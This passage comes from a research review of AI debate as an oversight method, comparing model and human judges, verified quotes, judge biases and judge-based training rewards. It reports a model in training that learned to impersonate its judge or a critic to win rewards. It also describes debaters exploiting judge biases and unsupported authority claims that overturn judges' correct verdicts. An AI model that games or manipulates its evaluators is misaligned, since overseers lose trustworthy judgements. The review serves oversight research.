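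A simpler check, which needs no new verdicts, is to have a program pick the debater with more verified quotes in each existing transcript. If the program were right about half the time, counting could not explain a judge's 76% accuracy. If it did nearly as well as the judge and usually agreed with it, counting would be a plausible explanation. Khan and colleagues published the average number of quotes for several debaters, but not separately for the correct and incorrect sides, so their figures do not settle the question. They do give some evidence against the crudest kind of counting, because the Claude debaters quoted most often but the GPT-4-Turbo debaters were generally more persuasive.

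The debaters' instructions may encourage counting. They describe verified quotes as crucial and tell each debater to point out when the opponent has offered no direct quotes. The debaters' remarks about quotes also complicate the tests, because they stay in the transcript after the tags change. A judge might read that a quotation failed the check and then see a tag showing that it passed. Excluding transcripts in which the debaters discuss the tags would be safer.

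### Labels, references and style

Researchers have studied similar weaknesses in model judges outside debate. *BiasScope* (2026) defines authority bias as relying too much on prestigious sources, or on phrases such as "studies show", and disregarding whether the content is logical, accurate or relevant.

According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found this weakness in 2024 when they compared human and model judges. They also found that judges could overlook misinformation and be swayed by attractive formatting. In another early study, Wu and Aji found that models preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones and justified the choice by praising the writing.

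Later experiments separated the effect of the label from that of the answer. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges compared two answers labeled by origin, and the researchers then swapped the labels. On ELI5, a set of questions that ask for explanations a beginner can follow, GPT-4o chose the first answer 18 percentage points more often when it was labeled "expert" and the second was labeled as being of unknown origin than when the labels were swapped. The label "human" produced a difference of seven points.

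*The Silent Judge* (2025), which seems to describe the same experiments, also covers labels that date the answers. On a set of creative-writing comparisons, swapping the labels "2025" and "1950" shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 points toward the text labelled as newer, but a Gemini model's by only four.

The judges in these experiments rarely mentioned the labels when they explained their choices, so an experimenter can't rely on a judge's written reasoning to find out what influenced its decision. A judge may write that one side has stronger verified evidence when it was responding to a confident tone. Editing the transcript and checking whether the decision changes is more reliable.

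*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes one way to create misleading answers for this test. A language model adds one or two invented citations and some academic jargon to a wrong answer, while keeping its central claim. It also rewrites the correct answer in a casual, hesitant and unformatted style. This makes the test demanding, but if the judge picks the wrong answer, either the false citations or the correct answer's weaker presentation could be the cause. Changing one answer at a time would separate these effects.

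The quotation check doesn't cover the prose around the quotes. Khan and colleagues told every debater to maintain a "scholarly yet assertive tone", which gives both sides the same target style but also encourages them to sound authoritative. An experimenter could measure how much tone affects the judge by rewriting one side's prose in a plainer or more hesitant style without changing its claims or quotes.

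### Judges that use tools themselves

In the reading test, the judge reads marks that a program has already made. A judge could instead call a search, lookup or code tool and choose what to check. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains that tools can supply facts the judge lacks, let it inspect parts of a source, or test whether an answer works.

For a debate about a hidden story, the simplest tool would be a word search that returned a few lines around each match. Unlike the tags, this would let the judge look for evidence that both debaters had left out, such as the sentence after a misleading quote. But every search would reduce the information asymmetry that the experiment depends on. An experimenter would have to limit the number of searches and measure how well the judge did with the search tool and no debaters. Otherwise, a gain from searching could be mistaken for a gain from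 debate.

Some systems use tools without giving the judge much control over them. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a code tool tests each of two answers. It can write tests and run them in several steps, but the final assessment uses only its conclusion. A separate version checks arithmetic because the ordinary code tool worked poorly on mathematics in preliminary tests. The model making the final choice still reads a mark, but this one concerns whether an answer is right rather than whether a quotation is genuine.

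Debaters can also have tools that the judge lacks. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave some debaters a calculator for 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They asked a model for wrong answers based on conceptual mistakes, such as subtracting the wrong number, rather than arithmetic errors, which a calculator would immediately expose.

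They measured how much better a debater scores for arguing the correct answer than for arguing the wrong one. In a simultaneous debate, their formula works out as:

score difference = 4*p* − 2

Here *p* is the probability the judge gives to the correct answer. The naive judge's average of 1.24 corresponds to a probability of about 81%, and the averages of 1.38 and 1.42 for simultaneous debate correspond to about 85%. But Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues do not report separate results for debaters with and without the calculator, so we cannot tell whether it helped. The judge had no tools, so the experiment also did not test how a judge with tools would perform.

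### When checking does not settle the verdict

A judge with its own tools may still be swayed by an unsupported claim. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four model judges on work done by AI agents, such as moving a database or fixing a software bug. The judges could read a full record of the agent's actions, run code, query databases and inspect files. Separate programs determined whether the agent had succeeded.

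Each judge assessed a case three times, and the majority decided its verdict. The researchers then added a note claiming, without evidence, that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The judge assessed the case three more times with this note. Every judge changed some of its correct verdicts on all five sets of tasks, and in the worst case 40% of them.

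In one example, an agent had moved a database and the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. Without the note, it gave the work a score of 0.99. With the note, it confirmed the same 200 rows but deferred to the expert, lowered the score to 0.70 and failed the agent.

Brown and colleagues had three models compare the judges' runs with and without the note and classify the harmful changes. In 67% of these cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.7, the judge investigated much as it had without the note and reached the correct conclusion, then reversed its verdict to match the note. The two open-weight judges, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, more often invented supporting evidence or stopped investigating too early. Opus 4.7 was also one of the three classifiers, so it helped classify its own mistakes.

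The Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often when they investigated for longer (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), while the open-weight judges did so less often (−0.12 and −0.27). All four correlations are weak, and difficult cases may both take longer and make a judge easier to sway. Still, the results suggest that telling a judge to investigate more would not reliably solve the problem.

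Brown and colleagues also tested how the wording of the note affected the judge, using a related task in which Sonnet 4.6 marked the kinds of error present in a failed attempt. Notes asserting that an error was present influenced the judge far more than notes asking it to check for one. A claim had more effect when it was attributed to a domain expert than to an earlier model judge, and when it used "definitely" rather than "might". But a note that named a source without asserting anything had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. Apparent authority therefore seems to have influenced this judge mainly by strengthening a claim.

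A note within the record of the agent's work had about half the effect of one in the judge's main instructions or at the end of the prompt. A debater's assertions appear within the transcript, so they may have less influence than these notes did. The finding also fits Khan and colleagues' success with stricter instructions and a reminder just before the verdict, although the two experiments used very different judges and tasks.

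Brown and colleagues tried four safeguards with Sonnet 4.6. The note always contradicted the judge's original verdict, so it was right whenever the judge had been wrong, and following it could correct a mistake as well as cause one.

| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
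| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist requiring evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that reverses unsupported failures | 16% | 29% |

Whether a safeguard improves accuracy depends on how often the judge is right without the note. Let *q* be that share. The warning saves 13 percentage points of the correct verdicts but gives up 18 points of the corrections, so it helps overall if:

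13*q* > 18(1 − *q*)

This is true when *q* is above about 58%. For the checklist, the threshold is about 85%. If these rates held for a judge that was right 76% of the time, it would benefit from the warning but become less accurate with the checklist. Brown and colleagues expect the warning and the guidance to work less well in practice, because they wrote both knowing what kind of note the judge would face.

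Khan and colleagues wanted their judge to defer to a tag it could not check, while Brown and colleagues wanted theirs to resist a claim it could check. A debate judge with a search tool would need to do both. Its instructions would have to explain that a verified tag is reliable evidence of what the text contains, but that neither the tag nor a debater's confidence proves the conclusion the debater draws from that text.

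All four of these judges were models, and direct comparisons of model judges with people using the same tool are hard to find. The closest work may be *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which studied how people and AI systems check facts in AI outputs. Choosing between human and AI ratings or combining them according to the AI's confidence was better than using either alone. An AI assistant also made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. Showing them only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. If model judges respond the same way, a tool that returns passages from the story would be safer than one that gives a verdict on which debater is right.

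### Correct objections that the judge did not use

A judge can also fail to use good evidence when nothing misleading accompanies it. For example, Kenton and colleagues found logic errors in debates without a source text, even though the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw. Only one of the 12 failed debates about PrOntoQA logic puzzles had another cause, which was that the debater with the correct answer had argued poorly.

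These puzzles give a list of rules and ask whether a conclusion follows. To create a wrong answer, Kenton and colleagues reversed statements in a correct chain of reasoning, for example by changing "is" to "is not". Suppose the rules are that cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous, and Fae is a cat. The wrong answer might be that carnivores are herbivorous, so Fae is too. Once the opponent points out the false statement, the judge only has to compare it with the rule. Gemini 1.5 Pro was both debater and judge in the main experiments, so it could apparently find a flaw as a debater but overlook the same flaw as a judge.

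The 12 errors on questions about common misconceptions had more varied causes. In six, the question was ambiguous and the debater with the wrong answer persuaded the judge to accept an interpretation that favored that answer. In two others, the judge was inattentive and the debater with the wrong answer drew its attention to only part of the question. Weak arguments for the correct answer caused two more errors, the judge's logic caused another, and the lack of outside information caused the last. So in at least eight of the 12, the debater with the wrong answer won by influencing how the judge read the question.

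An experimenter could test whether a judge uses objections by replacing a correct one with a vague complaint of the same length, such as a statement that the opponent's reasoning contains a mistake. If the verdicts stay the same, the judge was not using the specific objection. A second version could raise an equally precise but false objection against the correct answer. A judge that checks objections would reject the false one, while one swayed by the appearance of precision would accept both. This would help detect the behaviour Elasky and colleagues saw in their gpt-oss judge, which often summarised the critic's objections without checking them.

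## Comparing model judges with human judges

Irving and colleagues designed debate for a human judge. Model judges are attractive mainly because people are slow and expensive. The human trials by Khan and colleagues took more than a thousand hours of paid work. The loss in accuracy from replacing people with a model seems to depend on the task. Practised people were more accurate than the models of 2024 on questions about stories hidden from the judge, but models have done as well as people or better on questions about the real world, where a model may already know the answer.

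### People in every role

In 2023, Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and most of the others belonged to the research team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The interface highlighted verified quotes ("certified quotes" in their terms) in yellow and listed them beside the transcript in the order they appear in the story. This order can help a judge notice that a quotation comes from the wrong scene, which v_quote tags do not show.

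On each turn, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's final score was:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the final probability the judge gave the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who gives the correct answer 95% loses 0.07 points, and one who gives it 5% loses 4.3. A judge who reports 50% and stops at once scores −1. Judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their scores, but they competed on a leaderboard.

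| Who argued | Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

When people argued, debate made judges significantly more accurate than consultancy (p = 0.04) and took fewer rounds. It also revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%. When GPT-4 argued, the two protocols did not differ significantly.

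Except in human debates, the average judge would have scored better by reporting 50% and stopping immediately, despite being right at least 74% of the time. Overconfidence can produce this result. For example, a judge who is right 80% of the time but always 95% sure averages −0.92, and two extra rounds lower the score below −1.

No judge in this experiment read the whole story, so Michael and colleagues estimated the upper baseline from the debaters, who rated after each debate whether the official answer was correct. The estimate was about 92.5%, which happens to equal GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy with the text in the later study. Judges of human debates came within 8.5 points of that baseline on average, but they varied widely. The best two were right in all 36 debates they judged, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time.

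GPT-4 was a poor debater, partly because it offered little evidence. In debates between two copies of GPT-4, the judge saw an average of 127 new characters of quotation per round, out of a possible 500, while human debaters provided 362. Of the text GPT-4 quoted, 35% had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for people.

GPT-4 was also a poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the correct one. A judge who caught the model in a clumsy lie could tell that its answer was wrong, while an honest consultant might never remove the judge's doubts. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4.

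Some of GPT-4's weakness may have come from its instructions. Khan and colleagues began their human trials with the same long-context version of GPT-4 and no best-of-N sampling. Across all their trials with GPT-4 models, people who read finished transcripts judged 86–92% of the debates correctly. The two groups used different prompts, judges and questions, so the prompts may not explain the whole improvement.

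### Practised judges and model debaters

Khan and colleagues put more effort into preparing their judges. They hired 30 people at $35 an hour, who spent a week judging 24 questions from an easier part of QuALITY, with the correct answer shown after each verdict, and another week judging 24 hard questions without feedback. The researchers then removed anyone whose verdicts often disagreed with the others' or whose written explanations were poor. They did not select by accuracy, because an experimenter supervising a model on questions without known answers could not do so. The remaining 21 people completed one or two hours of calibration training and judged several smaller sets of questions over five weeks before the main test.

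That test produced 953 judgements on 47 questions. The interface showed verified quotes in green and unverified quotes in yellow. In some sessions the judge read a finished transcript, and in others the judge could question the debaters or the consultant. In the finished consultancy transcripts, GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions.

People were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% as naive judges. Debate's lead over consultancy was statistically significant when judges read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and, more narrowly, when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). Asking questions made no difference to people's accuracy in debate, although it lowered the accuracy of every model judge.

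Both research groups read the transcripts of debates that ended in mistaken verdicts and recorded what contributed to each mistake. A mistake can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Contributing cause in debates | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The debater with the correct answer chose evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| That debater did not answer the opponent's points | 21% | 26% |
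| The judge was inattentive | 38% | 25% |
| The judge relied on a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | Impossible, since every debate had three rounds |

The figures from Michael and colleagues come from only about two dozen debates that judges got wrong. In another 8% of these, the judge ended the debate immediately after switching to the other answer, so neither debater could respond to the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in such cases. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the number of rounds.

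Better debaters would help with the most common cause of error for both human and model judges. But weak debating can't explain all of GPT-4-Turbo's mistakes. GPT-4-Turbo was wrong in 24% of debates on these 47 questions, while people were wrong in 12% of debates between copies of the same debater. So the evidence was probably good enough for a careful human reader in roughly half of the debates that GPT-4-Turbo misjudged.

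Khan and colleagues classified only the human judges' mistakes, so the cause of GPT-4-Turbo's extra errors is unknown. The model may have reasoned poorly, which was the main cause of Gemini 1.5 Pro's mistakes on logic puzzles. Poor reasoning contributed to only 2% of the human judges' mistakes in these debates.

### What persuades people

After one of the early trials, 16 of the 21 judges completed a survey. Thirteen of them (81%) relied mostly on quotes when deciding, and 12 (75%) found debates easier to judge than consultancies. None usually made up their mind after the first round, and seven thought that more than three rounds would be useful.

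The human judges' answers about quotes are consistent with the ablation in which GPT-4-Turbo was most accurate with quotations alone. But people may be wrong about what influenced them, just as a model's written reasoning can omit the label that changed its choice. No human judge in this study saw the quotations without the arguments. Removing the arguments, or moving a verified tag from one quotation to another, would test people in the same way as models.

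Another trial suggests that people and models do not find the same debaters persuasive. Khan and colleagues had people judge debates between copies of Claude 2.1 and debates between copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Elo ratings based on model judges were 79 for Claude 2.1 and −60 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which implies that Claude 2.1 would win about 69% of debates between the two. But people's accuracy was very similar with both debaters. People were more accurate with GPT-4-Turbo, rated 141, even though Claude 2.1's rating is closer to GPT-4-Turbo's than to GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

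Accuracy is only an indirect measure of persuasiveness, and human judges did not see the two weaker models debate each other. Still, an experimenter who uses a model judge to choose debaters for a human audience should check some of the results with people.

### Confidence and pooled verdicts

The judges in Khan and colleagues' study stated their confidence in steps of five percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%. When they read finished debate transcripts, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. People were better calibrated in debate than in consultancy, where they were more easily misled. In debate they were slightly underconfident, whereas GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on the same transcripts.

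The human judges had trained for calibration and used a scale that did not let them claim certainty, so their results do not show that people are naturally better calibrated than models. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence in human debates were right only 88% of the time. Those judges were also too cautious when less sure, so training might need to address both overconfidence and underconfidence.

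Khan and colleagues also pooled the verdicts of up to six people on the same question. The best method added up the judges' confidence in each answer and chose the answer with the larger total. This raised accuracy in debate from 88% to 95–98%. If five judges were each right 88% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority would be right almost 99% of the time, so the people's mistakes overlapped only moderately.

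GPT-4-Turbo gained just four points from pooling three votes, but it reread the same debate each time, whereas each person read a newly generated one. A debater who missed the best quotation in one debate might find it in the next, while rereading a debate adds no evidence. Khan and colleagues do not know how much of the human gain came from combining judges and how much from combining debates. An experiment could separate the two by having a model judge several independent debates about each question. If most of the gain came from new debates, the model's accuracy should rise much more than it did with repeated votes.

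In their 2026 experiment without hidden text, Carro and colleagues also found that people gained from pooling their verdicts. When the verdicts were weighted by confidence and combined, groups were right 45.8% of the time before reading a debate and 65.3% afterwards (p = 0.028). Discussing the debate did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Discussion helped model judges only when the panel contained different models. In mixed panels of seven, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion (p = 0.006), though it had been 61.3% before the models read the debate. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority view whether or not it was right. The mixed panels also received different personas, so the benefit may not have come from the variety of models alone.

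### How large the gap is

On the hidden stories, people were more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo in every condition, but the size of their lead varied.

| What the judge had | People | GPT-4-Turbo | People's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and answers only (naive judge) | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% | 24 points |
| Debate | 88% | 76% | 12 points |

Debate added 28 points to the naive baseline for both human judges and GPT-4-Turbo. People were 12 points ahead with debate, the same lead they had before seeing any evidence. Taken at face value, this means that debate helped GPT-4-Turbo as much as it helped people, and that people were ahead only because they were better at guessing.

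The human baseline is too uncertain to support that conclusion. Khan and colleagues tested people as naive judges on 24 other questions, because someone who has already read a debate about a story cannot judge it naively. Those questions passed the same filters as the 47 in the main test, but they may have been easier or harder to guess. The 480 naive judgements would give a standard error of about two points if every guess were independent. But if people tend to make the same guess about a given question, the standard error depends more on the number of questions than on the number of guesses, and it could be as large as 10 points.

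Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 38 percentage points if they would have scored 50% on the 47 questions as naive judges, which would mean they used debate better than GPT-4-Turbo did. If they would have scored 68%, debate added only 20 points.

Debate lowered the error rate by 28 percentage points for both human judges and GPT-4-Turbo, but it removed a larger share of the humans' errors. Their error rate fell from 40% to 12%, a 70% reduction, while GPT-4-Turbo's fell from 52% to 24%, a 54% reduction.

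The performance gap recovered should allow for such differences, but it depends heavily on the upper baseline, and Khan and colleagues did not test people who had read the story. They cite the 89% accuracy that Pang and colleagues measured on the HARD questions, and they regard it as a lower bound because their own filters kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly.

| Assumed accuracy of people with the text | Basis | Gap recovered by people in debate |
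|---|---|---|
| 89% | Readers of all HARD questions | 0.97 |
| 92.5% | Debaters' ratings in the 2023 experiment | 0.86 |
| 100% | The original untimed readers of the filtered questions | 0.70 |

All three are higher than GPT-4-Turbo's 0.62. People would score that low only if the ceiling were 100% and their naive baseline were about 68%. The figures are therefore some evidence that people make better use of a debate, but they are not enough to estimate how much better.

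The consultancy results do not depend on the naive baseline, and they show a clearer difference. Rearranging the formula for accuracy in consultancy shows how much more often a judge believes correct consultants (*a*) than incorrect ones (*b*):

*a* − *b* = 2 × accuracy − 1

People judged consultants with 78% accuracy, which means they believed correct consultants 56 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy was 54%, a difference of only eight points, so it could hardly tell the two apart. In a debate, an opponent raises doubts that the judge would have to raise alone in consultancy. This would explain why switching from consultancy to debate raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 22 points and people's by only 10.

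Differences in preparation also affect the comparison. The human judges had weeks of practice, while GPT-4-Turbo judged without even the example debates that later improved its accuracy. But GPT-4-Turbo had itself scored the candidate arguments, so the ones used in the debates suited its preferences. The human judges did better even though the researchers had not selected the arguments to suit them.

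A cleaner experiment would use one set of new stories and give people and models the same transcripts. For each question, different people would serve as naive judges, debate judges and readers of the full text, so that all three accuracies came from the same material. No published study appears to have done this with a current frontier model and verified quotes.

### When default models match people

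Michael and colleagues noted that their judges began without strong opinions, and that debate might work differently on subjects people already have views about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 121 true or false claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. They screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o played both debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources that the judges could not consult.

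In debate, people's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, while in consultancy it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Sceptics and people with mainstream views both gained about seven points from debate. In consultancy, sceptics improved from 59.3% to 64.3%, but people with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to about 56%. The largest losses came when a mainstream judge began with the correct answer and the consultant argued against it. Only 39.5% of those judges were still right at the end.

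The human judges were overconfident in both protocols, especially when they were more than 80% sure. They were better calibrated after a debate than after a consultancy, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. These judges did not have the calibration training that Khan and colleagues' judges had, which may be why only these judges were overconfident.

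Rahman and colleagues then gave the same task to models.

| Judge | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, default | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, default | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters did not know | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters knew | 78.5% |

Each persona matched the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of a human participant. GPT-4o became more accurate with personas, whether or not the debaters could adapt their arguments to the persona. These figures were measured after the debate, and GPT-4o's training data probably included many of the facts, so they do not show how much it learned from the debaters. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change, and debate also beat consultancy on these with human judges.

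Personas are not a dependable way to improve a judge. Carro and colleagues also assigned beliefs to their model judges, half of them true and half false, and the judges became far less accurate, close to human level. They suggest that the difference depends on how strongly an assigned belief overrides what the model already knows. A model given a persona with sceptical views may still use its knowledge, whereas one directly instructed to believe something false may not.

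People and models can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Rahman and colleagues had default model judges repeat the human sessions, and the model and human judges agreed on 67.9% of debate verdicts. They compare this with the 50% expected from coin tosses. But two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree 58% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated, because they would often both be right. The observed agreement is only about 10 points higher, and part of that difference could arise because some claims are harder than others.

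If the human and model judges were each right about 70% of the time in those sessions, their rate of agreement implies that the verdicts they agreed on were right about 79% of the time. They disagreed in nearly a third of sessions, and in those each was right about half the time. Disagreement between a person and a model judging separately could therefore identify doubtful cases, much as showing a model the answers in both orders can.

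High agreement with human judges would not be enough to show that a model is a good judge. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), some models agreed with human ratings of debate speeches as closely as the human raters agreed with one another, and Qwen-72B agreed with them even more closely. But the raters assessed the quality of each speech, not whether its conclusion was true. A model that learned to rate speeches as people do could also learn to make the same mistakes about which conclusions are true.

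### Whether people correct themselves and models do not

Carro and colleagues make the strongest recent claim for human judges in the title of their October 2026 paper, which states that people correct their judgements through debate but weaker AI models do not. They wrote pairs of opposing statements about 10 subjects in science and technology, such as mirror-image molecules and the bioprinting of organs, and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides. Each of the 507 human participants judged only one session, so practice could not affect the results.

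Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028) in the group that read a debate and then judged the statements it was about. In the consultancy group, the change from 51.3% to 48.8% was not significant.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the usual effect, because this group's initial accuracy was unusually low. Two other groups also read debates, which they later discussed, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. The three gains average about 10 points. The first group's final accuracy of 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing, since the percentages imply a group of 92 people and therefore a standard error of about five points.

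The next table compares human judges with six of the eight model judges, none of which had instructions about what to believe. The fourth column shows how the number of wrong verdicts changed.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change in errors | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | −28% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | −37% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | −43% | 0.16 |
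| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | +6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | +11% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | +43% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | +90% | below 0.01 |

Debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy and removed a larger share of its errors than of people's, which contradicts the paper's title. The title's claim fits the small open-weight models much better. All three that Carro and colleagues tested became less accurate after debate, and Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell to chance because it switched from right to wrong answers on many questions.

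Most of the models had much less to gain than people, because the eight models started at about 80% on average and people at about 48%. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this difference and think that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, not when it has to change an existing belief.

Instructing models to hold true or false general beliefs about each subject brought the five larger models down to between 50% and 54% before the debate, which made the starting points closer to equal. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1% (p < 0.001) and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% (p = 0.022), gains similar to the average for people. The other three did not change significantly.

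Among judges assigned false beliefs, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%, a difference that can't be seen in the averages. A model acting out a false belief differs from a person who doesn't know the answer, though, because it has to follow instructions to answer from the assigned point of view and also to change its mind if the debate gives strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues accept that some of the results may reflect how each model balanced these instructions.

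The experiment had no hidden text and no program to check quotations, so a debater with the false statement could present invented evidence that the judge could not check. People who knew little about the subject still gained from these debates, but models had to weigh unverified arguments against facts they had often learned in training. GPT-4-Turbo did correct its judgements through debates about a hidden story, where it had no such prior knowledge and a program verified the quotes.

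## Training the judge and using its verdict as a reward

In most of the experiments so far, the judge's verdicts were used only to measure accuracy. Developers want such verdicts mainly for training, where a model is rewarded for whatever wins the judge's approval and becomes more likely to do it again. A judge that evaluates finished debates well can still be a poor source of rewards, because training changes the arguments the judge will read next.

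### Why a reward needs a better judge

Suppose a judge is right about 90% of ordinary answers but approves any answer that includes a claim that an expert has checked it. If one answer in 200 includes this claim, the flaw lowers the judge's accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and a test on existing transcripts would probably not reveal it. During training, those answers get the full reward every time, so the model writes more of them. Once most answers include the claim, the judge approves almost everything. Researchers call this reward hacking, or judge hacking when the reward comes from a judge.

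A model can quickly learn to manipulate the judge that rewards it. In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model's approval as the reward and no opponent. The model learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained them when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

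*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a related failure in models that train on their own verdicts. The method assumes that a model's verdict on an answer reliably reflects whether the answer is correct, but Zhou found that it does not.

A judge's bias is more dangerous in training if debaters can learn to exploit it. If the program randomises the answer order, a debater cannot choose to come first, so a positional preference only adds noise to the rewards. But debaters control the length and tone of their arguments and the number of quotations, so they can learn to exploit a judge that is wrongly swayed by any of these. Training therefore depends on the judge's accuracy on arguments from models that have already trained against it.

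### Training a debater and a judge on hidden stories

In the experiment behind the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan trained debaters on QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. The debater and the judge both began as fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had not engaged with their opponents over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan had each debater write one opening statement against an imagined opponent.

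Each training debate went as follows:

1. The debater model wrote one argument for each of the two answers.
2. A program marked the quotations as verified or unverified.
3. The judge read the question, the answers and both arguments, and gave a numerical score (a logit) to each of the letters A and B.
4. Each argument earned a reward equal to the judge's score for its own answer minus the score for the other answer.
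5. Reinforcement learning made the debater more likely to write arguments like the winning one and less likely to write arguments like the losing one.
6. In some runs, the judge also trained on a share of the debates, learning to predict the correct answer from the arguments.

If *s*ₐ and *s*ᵦ are the judge's scores for answers A and B, the rewards are:

reward for the argument for A = *s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ

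reward for the argument for B = *s*ᵦ − *s*ₐ

For example, suppose the judge gives A a score of 2.1 and B a score of 0.6. The argument for A gets a reward of +1.5 and the argument for B gets −1.5. A difference of 1.5 means the judge gives A a probability of about 82%, since 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.5) ≈ 0.82.

This calculation does not use the correct answer, so if B is correct, training has reinforced a misleading argument. The reward also grows with the judge's confidence. A judge that is 99% sure of A produces a reward of about 4.6, three times as large. An overconfident judge's mistakes therefore reinforce misleading arguments more strongly than a hesitant judge's do.

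Radhakrishnan at first added a second reward from a preference model, which scores text by how much people would like it. Later experiments gave similar results without this second reward.

Radhakrishnan trained the judge on some of the 1,586 training questions and tested it on 500 others. For comparison, Radhakrishnan also trained a naive judge on the correct answers.

| Training step | Judge with the debate | Naive judge | Difference |
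|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The judge that read debates learned something it could apply to other stories, whereas the naive judge could memorise the answers to its training questions, which did not help it with new ones. Each version of the debate judge assessed the same range of debaters, so the gain should come from the judge's training and not from better arguments. But the naive judge's 67% is well above chance, so the debates had less room to improve on it.

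Later versions of the trained debater won more debates, and best-of-N sampling raised their Elo ratings further. Radhakrishnan read roughly 30 debates without knowing which version had written them, and thought that training had improved the choice of evidence. But the judge was not clearly more accurate when the debaters were stronger. When one debater was much stronger than the other, the judge often followed the stronger one whether or not it was right. Fifty steps of training made the judge less vulnerable to such mismatches, but it still made many mistakes.

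Training a judge this way requires known correct answers, but debate is meant for questions without them. Radhakrishnan proposed testing whether the judge's skill carries over by training it on several tasks with known answers, freezing it, and then training a debater against it on a new task. If the frozen judge remained accurate as the debater improved, it might be usable on questions without known answers. The wider research plan would also let a debate end undecided, so the judge need not reward either side when neither has made a clear case.

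### Self-play and a more accurate judge

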